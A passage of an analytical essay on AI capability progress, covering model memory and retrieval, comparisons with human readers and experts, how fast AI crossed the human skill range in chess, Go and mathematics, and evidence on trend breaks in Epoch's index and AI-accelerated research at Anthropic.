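The argument for a sudden jump treats models' memory and reading as a reserve that they can't yet use. How large and usable that reserve is depends on where a model keeps its information. Some is in the weights (the parameters that pretraining adjusts), some is in the context window, and some is in outside collections that the model can search.

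### Three stores

Much of a model's factual knowledge lies in its feed-forward layers, which work rather like a lookup table. The words "Elvis Presley was born in" activate certain parameters, which raise the probability of "Tupelo". *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trains small models on random data, which contains no patterns to learn, and finds that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) calculates that a founding year in the last five centuries takes about 9 bits, so a model needs two or three parameters to store one.

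Language models can memorise text after seeing it only a few times. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained models on 600 sentences from recent blog posts. After seeing each sentence once, the models could tell the old sentences from new ones more reliably than people had in a similar experiment in 1967. After three exposures, most of the models could complete a sentence almost word for word from its first half. Exact recall fell steeply over the first ten updates of further training on other text, although one model still retained some of the sentences after 100,000 updates.

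A language model's memory for text in its context window is nearly exact. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023), Vaidya, Turek and Huth showed short passages to 100 people and to GPT-2 several times in a row, occasionally asking for the next word. On the first showing, people and GPT-2 did about equally well, and the same words were hard for both. From the second showing on, GPT-2 was almost perfect, while people improved only modestly. The researchers traced the difference to parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it.

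Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024) found in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* that this copying ability developed suddenly, after about 1 percent of training. But even models with 14 million parameters, far too small to write a decent essay, acquired it, so models have had this advantage all along.

A text collection outside the model can be as large as its owner can afford to store and search. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces MassiveDS, a public collection of 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers and code.

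For comparison, Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and put the average adult's silent reading speed at 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. Someone who reads for two hours a day for 70 years, a generous assumption, gets through

238 × 120 × 365 × 70 ≈ 730 million words

Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give 15 trillion words as the training text of Llama 3, a model that Meta released in 2024. That figure is really a count of tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, the comparison is:

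| Text | Size in tokens | Time for this reader |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3's training text | 15 trillion | 15,000 lifetimes |
| MassiveDS | 1.4 trillion | 1,400 lifetimes |
| A large context window | 1 million | 26 days |

A model doesn't keep all the text it trains on. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters can store 1.44 trillion bits, or about a tenth of a bit for each of 15 trillion training tokens. If a typical token takes 3.3 bits to store, the amount needed to pick one out of ten equally likely tokens, the model could store at most about 3 percent of its training text word for word. That would still be more text than a person could read in 400 lifetimes.

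### Better than people at predicting the next word

By 2022, language models had already passed people at predicting the next token, the task they train on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token in passages from the web. The people were right 29 percent of the time, and GPT-3 was right 56 percent. A model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice hardly helped, since seven people who continued for about five hours still scored around the average.

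The comparison is a little unfair to people, who don't think in tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. A single guess also doesn't show how likely a person thinks the other words are. In another experiment, 54 people judged the relative chances of two candidate tokens. The researchers estimated human perplexity from these judgements, and it was again worse than that of small models.

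An earlier estimate, from a 2020 presentation, put human perplexity at about 12, better than GPT-3's 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues reject the human figure because earlier researchers had reached it by extrapolating far beyond their data, which were ratings of how human various sentences sounded. In a closer comparison, on the transcript of a podcast, a group of 50 people scored 28 percent correct and GPT-2 scored 36 percent.

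Oh and Linzen attribute the models' lead to the amount of text they train on, their long-term memory for it, and their near-perfect short-term memory for the text in front of them. A model may retain Elvis's birthplace, which few readers know, after only a handful of mentions in its training text. It can also copy a minor character's name from hundreds of pages earlier in a long Russian novel, when a reader may have forgotten the character.

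Reading times provide some evidence for this explanation. People read predictable words faster, so a model that predicts the same words as a reader should also predict where the reader slows down. Until about 2022, researchers found that models that predicted words better also matched reading times better, but since then they have found the reverse. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) compared seventeen models from three families with the reading times of 181 people reading stories and 10 people reading newspaper editorials. The smallest model in each family matched best. Larger models were especially poor at predicting reading times for names, which suggests that they had learned names the readers didn't know. Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary, because most of these studies used ordinary texts and didn't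 test what each reader already knew.

Surpassing people at next-word prediction did little for models' writing, which matters for the dispute about jumps. Small models of GPT-2's generation already predicted web text better than people, but they couldn't write an essay worth commissioning. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that models' lead may reflect how much general knowledge they store, and that a good predictor may still be a poor planner. For example, a mystery writer has to know the solution before planting the first clue, which takes a different skill from guessing the next word of someone else's mystery.

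### How retrieval works

The retrieval system that Shao and colleagues built prepares an index before anyone asks a question. Software cuts the collection into passages of 256 words, and a small neural network converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. These vectors make up the index. When a question arrives, the network converts it into a vector too, and the software finds the passages whose vectors are closest. A slower but more accurate program can re-rank the best candidates. The software then puts the top three passages into the context window just before the question, with the best one last, and the model answers.

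An older method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't need a neural network.

Shao and colleagues found that retrieval can substitute for model size when a task depends on facts. A version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, searching a collection of fewer than 100 billion tokens, answered trivia questions better than the 13-billion version did without retrieval. On the MMLU exam questions, which require more reasoning, larger collections helped every model, but the smaller model with retrieval never matched the larger one. Results on a medical exam were mixed.

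Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, varied the size of the collection and the size of the model together. The table shows how often three models gave exactly the right answer to questions that people had typed into Google:

| Documents searched | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 28.5% | 30.2% | 32.5% |
| 44 million | 32.3% | 33.4% | 34.7% |
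| 88 million | 34.4% | 35.6% | 37.1% |
| 264 million | 34.9% | 35.8% | 37.7% |

The biggest gain came from going from no retrieval to a collection of 22 million documents, which let models answer between 16 and 21 percent of the questions they had got wrong without it. Doubling the collection to 44 million documents added only about 3 or 4 points, though this still helped more than doubling the size of the model. Tripling the collection from 88 million documents to 264 million added less than one percentage point.

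Ning and colleagues also found that larger collections helped because the right answer turned up more often among the retrieved passages. The share of those answers that the models managed to use stayed roughly constant, so retrieval gave the models more facts without making them better at using them. If a model's essays are held back by its judgement, a larger collection won't improve that judgement.

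Models have access to enormous collections, but their ability to find the right page has not grown in proportion. *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?* (2025) reports that vector search becomes less accurate as the collection grows. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, compared several methods on collections that differed in size by a factor of about 450, keeping the questions and the relevant documents the same. Above roughly 10 million tokens, BM25, an old keyword method, led at every size the methods shared, and at full size its margin was nearly 20 points. Letting a model direct its own search worked best after BM25 had produced a ranked list.

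### Summarising research against experts

Language models should be well suited to writing literature reviews because they can read a great deal, and several groups have compared them with experts at this task. In *OpenScholar* (2024), experts compared model answers to research questions with 108 answers written by other experts. GPT-4o without retrieval won 31 percent of the comparisons. With OpenScholar, a system that retrieves passages from scientific papers, it won 70 percent. In Elo terms, it went from 139 points below the experts to 147 above them.

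This is the closest the evidence on memory comes to the jump that the threshold argument predicts. Developers added one missing component, and a model went from clearly worse than experts to clearly better. A small model with 8 billion parameters, trained for the purpose, matched the experts at 51 percent.

But the OpenScholar systems wrote much more than the experts. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that the two systems' answers averaged 1,447 and 706 words, against 424 for the experts', and that the researchers attribute the wins mainly to the greater breadth and depth of information. The experts might have won more often if they had written another 300 words. Still, producing more information in the same time is an advantage, and volume of information also seems to explain much of AI's edge in persuasion. The work appeared in Nature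 in February 2026, and Nature Asia (2026) adds the researchers' caution that such systems cannot fully automate the job.

Full-length reviews are harder. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, recruited 105 people who had written AI papers and gave them pairs of anonymous reviews in their own fields. Models won only 208 of the 904 decisive comparisons with human drafts, or 23 percent. The judges also compared particular qualities. The best system's distance from the human drafts was:

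| Quality | Elo points behind | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting claims with citations | 29 | 46% |
| Covering the literature | 155 | 29% |
| Organising the field | 180 | 26% |
| Suggesting research | 199 | 24% |
| Overall usefulness | 220 | 22% |

Models nearly matched people at finding a citation for a claim but did much worse at deciding how a field fits together or what it should do next, as one would expect if they lacked judgement. More surprisingly, the judges thought that people, who had read far less, had cited a more complete set of relevant papers. Access to the papers evidently doesn't ensure that a model will pick the relevant ones. The leading system was GPT-5.2, which is about a year older than the best models now available, so the gap may have narrowed since.

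*DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for a newer system. The system reads whole papers rather than just abstracts, sorts them into groups, compares the papers within each group and checks its citations as it writes. In blind comparisons, experts preferred its reviews to human ones 83 percent of the time, and always preferred them for depth. On quality of writing, its reviews won only half the comparisons. The team was testing its own system and collected just 24 judgements, against the hundreds in LitReview Arena, so the LitReview Arena result deserves more weight for now. If a larger test confirms DeepSurvey's lead, better organisation of the reading will have taken machine reviews from well below human ones to well above them within about a year.

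*Human researchers are superior to large language models* asked models to find and summarise studies of a treatment for prostate cancer, then checked their work against an existing human review. Because that review defined the right answers, the models could at best have matched it, so the comparison is less informative than the paper's title suggests.

### "Read everything, discovered little"

Sceptics ask why models with such a large reserve of knowledge went so long without discovering anything by connecting parts of it. They argue that a person who knew a tenth as much medicine and chemistry as GPT-4 would surely have noticed that a puzzle in one field had its solution in the other, yet models trained on both literatures seemed to make no such connections.

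A model can read two papers without comparing them. Someone who has read 5,000 papers could in principle compare 12.5 million pairs. A model trained on 50 million papers could compare about 1.25 quadrillion, which would take 40 years at a million pairs a second. Training doesn't make these comparisons, because the model processes one stretch of text at a time and adjusts its parameters to predict that text. The model may first combine two facts it has learned when a question calls for both. The number of useful combinations still to be made therefore grows with reading, but so does the number of worthless ones, and choosing among them takes the kind of judgement that models have lacked.

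When someone asks the right question, retrieval can help connect findings. In *DeepER-Med* (2026), eleven experts compared four systems' answers to 100 medical questions. In 27 cases they preferred DeepER-Med's answer because it identified previously unrecognised connections that the literature supported. These connections are well short of discoveries, since nobody had yet tested them in a laboratory or a clinic, but they are more than one would expect if the objection were right.

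The mathematical results of 2025 and 2026 are stronger evidence against the objection that models know everything and discover nothing. AI has now solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so the objection is no longer true. Developers had already given models most of the published mathematics years before. The models improved mainly in their ability to reason at length, which developers trained by rewarding correct answers. This supports the people who expect a jump on one point, since knowledge the models already had became far more useful once another ability caught up.

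It supports them less on writing, where no program can check the result. An essayist who connects the decline of letter-writing with the rise of the detective novel may have a brilliant idea or a silly one. So the objection still has some force in history, criticism and philosophy, where a person has to judge whether a new connection is any good.

### Where more knowledge stops helping

Some researchers have found tasks on which larger models do no better than small ones. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested two families of models on mathematics questions from MMLU. As models in one family grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, loss fell by 31 percent but accuracy stayed between 19 and 20 percent, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

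Marín calls this a ceiling on knowledge, but these are exam questions in algebra and other mathematics, which test more than recall. The models were also old when Marín ran the experiments in January 2024. GPT-3 had needed 175 billion parameters to beat chance on MMLU as a whole, so the scores were probably flat because the models were still too weak for the test. Later models do far better, so the finding is weak evidence of a lasting limit.

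Li's results suggest that a model's size sets a stubborn limit on how many facts it knows. Li asked models 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, and accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters, so going from 100 billion parameters to a trillion added only about as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion. Small models now reason about as well as much larger ones did a few years ago, but Li found no sign that newer models, despite better training methods, know more facts than older ones of the same size. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name both the subfield and one real work of a computer scientist whose papers had 10 to 50 citations.

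Someone who asks about one obscure subject may still see a leap. For years, Li and a few colleagues have asked new models about a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could confirm that the contest existed but gave made-up names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. Over many such subjects, the leaps average out into a smooth and rather slow rise, so memory in the weights is unlikely to cause a sudden jump.

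Retrieval gets around the limit on size but introduces new errors. Ai2 helped to build OpenScholar, and its *Now in Nature* (2026) says that general-purpose systems often cite irrelevant work or invent sources. Retrieval greatly reduces the number of invented sources, but making citations relevant is harder. DeepSurvey's citations were much better than those of its rivals, yet the model that graded them rated only 57 percent as relevant to the claims they accompanied. An argument that depends on several such citations will often rest on at least one irrelevant source.

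A retrieved source can also contradict what a model learned in training. Armeni and colleagues mention an experiment in which small models were given the statement that the capital of Poland is London and still tended to answer Warsaw. This tendency protects a model from false sources, but it could also keep the model from using a true source that reports something new.

The most basic doubt is whether a large memory conceals a lack of understanding. A model that has read ten thousand essays on capital punishment can write a respectable one by recombining them, and a reader who has seen only a few won't notice. Human judges may then credit it with skill at argument that it lacks. Experiments by Morris and colleagues provide a partial answer. Their models memorised training data until they reached capacity, then memorised less and began to generalise as the data grew further. A large model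 with a tenth of a bit of capacity per token has to rely mostly on general patterns. But popular subjects recur so often in the training text that it may well have room for the standard arguments about them. A debate on a proposal made last week would be a better test, because the model could retrieve the facts but nobody would yet have written the arguments.

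## How quickly AI has crossed the range of human skill, and whether the overall trend has jumped

AI has already gone from beginner level to outperforming skilled people in several fields. AI Impacts (2020) measured how long this took in four games and in image recognition. For each task, it chose a low and a high human score, found when a program first reached each, and counted the years between.

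| Task | Lower end | Upper end | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Best human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Best player, 2017 | Over 30 |
| Draughts | Beginner | Above the best players | Over 30 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner | High professional level | About 20 |
| Image classification | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

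The evidence for the early dates is much weaker than for the late ones. For chess, AI Impacts relied on a graph in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows a program at 800 rating points, a beginner's level, in 1957 but gives no source. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1,000 points in about 1950. AI Impacts used Moravec's date because he seemed more reliable and it preferred to err towards a narrow human range. It dated the end of the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka had 2902 points and the top human rating was 2851. It did not use the computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, because the weaker player sometimes wins a match. Using that win as the end date would make the crossing 40 years long.

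Early Go programs rarely played in human tournaments, so they had no ratings, and estimates of their level are informed guesses, some by David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading programs. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) concludes that programs had passed beginners by 1987, possibly long before, since the first program dates from 1968. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and that October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, a lead of about 363 Elo points. So even if AlphaGo had been lucky in May and would normally have won only 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have been his equal.

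### Where the range begins

The three years for pictures and the decades for games are hard to compare because the human scores are very different. In the picture task, a person sees a photograph from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and may name five categories, one of which has to be right. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the researchers and a few friends tried the task with no time limit. Five people got between 74 and 89 percent right, and their median, 81 percent, became the lower end of the human range. The upper end was 94.9 percent, the score of the better of two people who had learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred images.

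AlexNet passed the lower score in 2012, with 84.7 percent, and another network passed the higher one in 2015, with 95.5 percent. If AI Impacts had set the lower end at the best of the five people's scores instead of the median, the crossing would have taken about one year, because programs did not reach 89 percent until 2014.

The range of human skill in chess ends with the best of millions of players, many of whom have studied since childhood. Nobody classifies ImageNet photographs for a living, and the top of that range is someone who had practised for a short time. This alone would make the ImageNet range much narrower, so programs would have crossed it sooner even if they had improved at the same pace on both tasks.

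The lower end matters just as much in chess. AI Impacts cites ratings of about 800 for a beginner, 1500 for an average player and 2200 for a professional. Programs gained 2,102 points in 49 years, or about 43 a year. If they had improved at exactly that pace throughout, the crossing would have taken:

| Starting from | Rating | Years to pass the best human |
|---|---|---|
| A beginner | 800 | 49 |
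| An average player | 1500 | 33 |
| A professional | 2200 | 16 |

People who disagree about how fast models are passing writers may be counting from different starting points, such as the first model that wrote a coherent paragraph or the first that wrote a column worth printing. An editor who sees only professional work will see the same models pass human writers in much less time than a schoolteacher will.

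Yudkowsky claims that the whole range of human ability, from the village idiot to Einstein, is narrow. The longer crossing times are therefore evidence against his claim, but not strong evidence, because calendar time also depends on effort and equipment. For most of those 49 years, a small number of people wrote chess programs for slow computers. Language models have had far more money and far faster chips, so they might cross an equally wide range of skill in much less time. Mathematics is a good place to check this, because language models started near the bottom of the human range.

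### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In October 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math word problems. A bright pupil of about thirteen should be able to solve them all. GPT-3, trained specially for the task, solved about a third, and 55 percent when a second model picked the best of many attempts. In March 2023 GPT-4 solved 92 percent.

Competition mathematics problems were harder for models. When Hendrycks and colleagues released the MATH benchmark in March 2021, the best model they tried scored 6.9 percent. They also gave twenty of the problems to a few university students. One who disliked mathematics scored 40 percent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 percent. In the summer of 2021, professional forecasters expected the best model to reach about 13 percent by June 2022, but Google's Minerva scored 50 percent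 that month. In September 2024, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, scored about 95 percent on a sample of the problems. Models took a little over two years to go from just above the student who disliked mathematics to just above the medallist, although the human scores are rough because they come from only twenty problems.

The sharpest single step in the record came with o1. On the 2024 AIME, an exam American students take to qualify for the math olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems, and o1, released four months later, solved 74 percent. Part of this increase comes from the scoring, because AIME answers are marked only right or wrong and each takes many steps to reach. But OpenAI had also changed its method by training o1 to reason at length.

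In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind worked from the problems in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits. Each solved five problems and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold, though some of the teenage contestants solved all six.

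Models then moved on to problems that nobody had solved. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved one of the many questions left by Paul Erdős, more or less on its own. AI produced harder results later that year. The biggest was a proof in November of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

The crossing time again depends on where one starts:

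| Starting level | Models reached it | Time until the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| A bright schoolchild | March 2023 | 3 years 8 months |
| An olympiad silver medallist | July 2024 | 2 years 4 months |
| An olympiad gold medallist | July 2025 | 1 year 4 months |

AI Impacts objected to ending the chess range with Deep Blue's win, because a single win does not show that the winner is better overall. The same objection applies to using the Riemann hypothesis as the upper end of the range in mathematics, and nobody keeps ratings for research mathematicians. If models are still worse than the best people at choosing problems or building theories, they have not crossed the whole range. Still, proving what no mathematician could prove is a demanding standard, and by this measure models crossed the range in mathematics more than ten times as fast as programs did in chess.

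Language models crossed the range of human skill in competition mathematics in several steps. They reached the level of a schoolchild, then a reluctant student, a silver medallist and a gold medallist, and each model led for months before a better one replaced it. In autumn 2023, models could barely manage competition problems, and a student who started a mathematics degree then could have seen the whole crossing by graduation.

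### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet was also about the olympiad. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He put the chance that an AI would win gold under contest conditions by the 2025 olympiad at less than 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16. The two gold-medal scores in July 2025 settled the bet in Yudkowsky's favour.

This result is only modest evidence about whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is right in general. Yudkowsky gave it about twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted both equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, or 67 percent against 33. Christiano valued a loss at one "bit" of credit, which is the same twofold shift. He also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30 percent to 50, slightly more than the 46 percent that doubling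 the odds would give.

The bet was only about when AI would win gold, which happened sooner than Christiano expected. A year earlier, AI had earned a silver medal, one point short of gold, which is the kind of slightly worse forerunner that his argument predicts. AI's progress in mathematics came in smaller steps than Yudkowsky's examples of sudden inventions would suggest.

### How Epoch AI merges benchmarks

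Mathematics might be unusual, since developers can check answers automatically and have worked hard on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to measure progress more generally. It combines 41 benchmarks, few of which any one model has taken in full. A computer program gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, then adjusts all these numbers together until they fit the recorded scores as well as possible. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

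score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model at 140 should score 12 percent, one at 150 should score 50, one at 160 should score 88 and one at 170 should score 98. Above that, the benchmark can barely distinguish between models, because they all score close to 100. Harder benchmarks are then needed, and the program can place them on the same scale because some models have been tested on both kinds. If models that score 90 percent on one test score 15 percent on another, the second test must be harder, and how much harder depends on the two curves.

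Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses an arbitrary scale with no maximum. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two scores determine the rest of the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points came with roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR measures. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a given reliability. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every four months, and a gain of 6 points a year means it doubles about every ten.

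Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which makes it look more capable than it is. Epoch reduces this problem by running many of the tests itself. A more serious limitation for writing is that the index includes only benchmarks scored between 0 and 1. This excludes tests in which judges choose between two answers, which is how essays and stories are usually evaluated. Changes in a model's index score therefore may not reflect changes in how well it writes fiction.

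### The break of 2024

In an earlier analysis, Epoch estimated that the index's pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, using data that went back to 2021 and were very uncertain before 2023. Its newer analysis treats reasoning models separately and estimates that they have advanced by 14 points a year, against 6 for the older kind. Either way, this is a trend break, because the pace of progress roughly doubled and has stayed at the higher level for two years.

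The trend also jumped when the first reasoning models came out on 12 September 2024. On that date, Epoch's trend line for older models stood at 132.6, and the line for reasoning models started at 137.3. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, which is far below AI Impacts' thresholds but large for this field.

Every measure in Epoch AI's study of acceleration sped up except the one based on WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks like this, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If the choice of training tasks is the reason, progress may also not have accelerated in 2024 on other skills that developers were not training for, perhaps including fiction.

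### A second break, or the first one again?

Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, predicted 168 for that week, with a 90 percent interval from 164.5 to 174. The model was six points, or about five months of progress, ahead of the trend and at the top of the interval. The comparison is slightly rough because Epoch changed its statistical method that month, and scores have since moved by about a point on average. Epoch also warns in its newsletter that the score is "just one data point".

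Claude Fable 5, which led in June, had scored 162.5. The top score then rose to 174 in five months, a pace of about 28 points a year, or twice the rate since 2024. Many people who saw such figures concluded that progress had sped up again and that AI systems were now helping to build their successors.

The blogger nostalgebraist disagreed in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, attributing the frontier's two apparent doublings in speed to two companies that each doubled their own rate of progress once, about a year apart. In this account, which looks at each company's best models separately, OpenAI's rate roughly doubled in 2024. Its models took the lead, and for a while its trend was the frontier's trend. Anthropic's rate did not rise in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, and because it had started slightly higher, Anthropic overtook OpenAI.

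Epoch's scores bear out the part about Anthropic:

| Period | Anthropic's best score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to October 2024 | 119.5 to 134.3 | 11.5 |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 134.3 to 146.9 | 13.5 |
| September 2025 to November 2026 | 146.9 to 174 | 24 |

Rates calculated from only two endpoints are rough, and the 2023 score could easily be off by five points. Even so, there is little sign of a change in 2024 and a clear sign of one afterwards.

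nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's break may be the same event as OpenAI's, the start of reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale, which simply reached Anthropic later. Nobody credited AI assistants with the first break, because they were not yet good enough to help much. So a break of the same size and shape doesn't need AI assistance to explain it either.

The two explanations predict different rates of progress in 2027. If a new training method caused the speedup, the pace should hold steady at its new level, with Anthropic's models gaining about 24 points a year. If AI assistance is the cause, the pace should keep rising, because better models should provide more assistance. A few more releases from each company may be enough to show which explanation is right. Until then, nostalgebraist's has the advantage of needing only a cause that we already know can double the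 rate.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best evidence for the other explanation comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal records of test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

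The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Including other companies' models lowers the central estimate to 1.4 times. METR says this could be because the Anthropic-only method understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

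METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other causes probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. So nostalgebraist's account could be partly right, since a new training method could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could be sustaining it.

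METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The published index scores support a faster pace fairly well, but the claim about its cause depends on METR's judgement of material that outsiders can't see.

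The commenter dprkay redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that the published scores also fit quite well with a one-off jump at Mythos, Anthropic's family of larger models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, and dprkay accepts that. On this reading, a forecaster who extends the doubled rate will overestimate future progress, because the jump would not repeat every year.

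Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it would be remarkable if AI doubled the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If the two normally contribute equally and only methods speed up, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If methods normally contribute twice as much as computing power, they have to improve two and a half times as fast.

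Better methods require both researchers' labour and experiments, which use computing power. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold gain in methods then requires four to nine times as much labour. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, Cotra estimates that today it takes about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve, though people often overestimate how much a tool helps them. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

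### What the AI Futures Project made of it

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Within a week, its forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI alone, five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4 percent, even in their most aggressive model.

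They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, depending on the forecaster. That work includes writing essays, speeches and legal arguments.

Some of their dates don't assume an explosion. Extending the recent pace in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in their assumptions. Extrapolating from staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027, but it moved later when they also assumed that the acceleration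 in May had been only 1.2-fold. They call the analysis preliminary and say it may contain mistakes.

If they are right, the old arguments about memory and judgement may matter less for when models pass the best writers. AI researchers would work out how to train judgement along with everything else, and models would pass humans at the remaining skills in quick succession. But every estimate here starts from tasks with clear answers, and a research system that improves whatever it can measure would first need a good way to measure the quality of an essay.

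### Benchmarks against the laboratories' own work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their own staff use AI. Naam compared the length of task that models complete in this data with the length implied by benchmark scores, both at 80 percent reliability. For the same models, the length implied by benchmarks was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 110.

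Benchmarks implied that the best models of September 2026 could do tasks of 26.7 hours, or about three days' work. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. A system that reliably does 12 minutes' work is a good assistant, but it would have to do three days' work as reliably to be close to replacing a researcher.

Naam argues that benchmarks have to be graded mechanically, so they favour neat tasks over the messy ones that fill a working day. This fits what Epoch found when it gave models its own staff's work. The same problem applies to writing, where hardly any task is neat.

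An 80 percent standard can understate a model's ability, though, when users make requests that no model could fulfill. If a fifth of researchers' requests at every task length are impossible or hopelessly vague, no model can succeed more than 80 percent of the time even on short tasks, and its measured horizon will be tiny however capable it is. The objections to the comparison that Naam considers include impossible tasks and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies whose data are public.

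A gap in level doesn't by itself show a difference in speed either. If the real horizon were always a thirtieth of the benchmark one, both would double equally often, and the forecasts would be too early only by the time five doublings take, which is about 20 months at one doubling every four months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, which is the more damaging part of the objection. That finding needs repeating, because it covers only four months at one company.

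The same OpenAI data give another reason for caution about METR's estimate. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that researchers' use of AI coding tools had grown about tenfold since July and that each contributor was producing around eight times as much code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. If AI were doubling the speed of research at Anthropic, a rival with nearly equal models should see a similar speedup. In Cotra's model, a shortage of computing power for experiments would produce this pattern, because labour is only half of what discovery needs. OpenAI may also be using its models differently from Anthropic. Either way, the strongest evidence so far for self-accelerating progress comes from one company.

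### Delays that look like jumps

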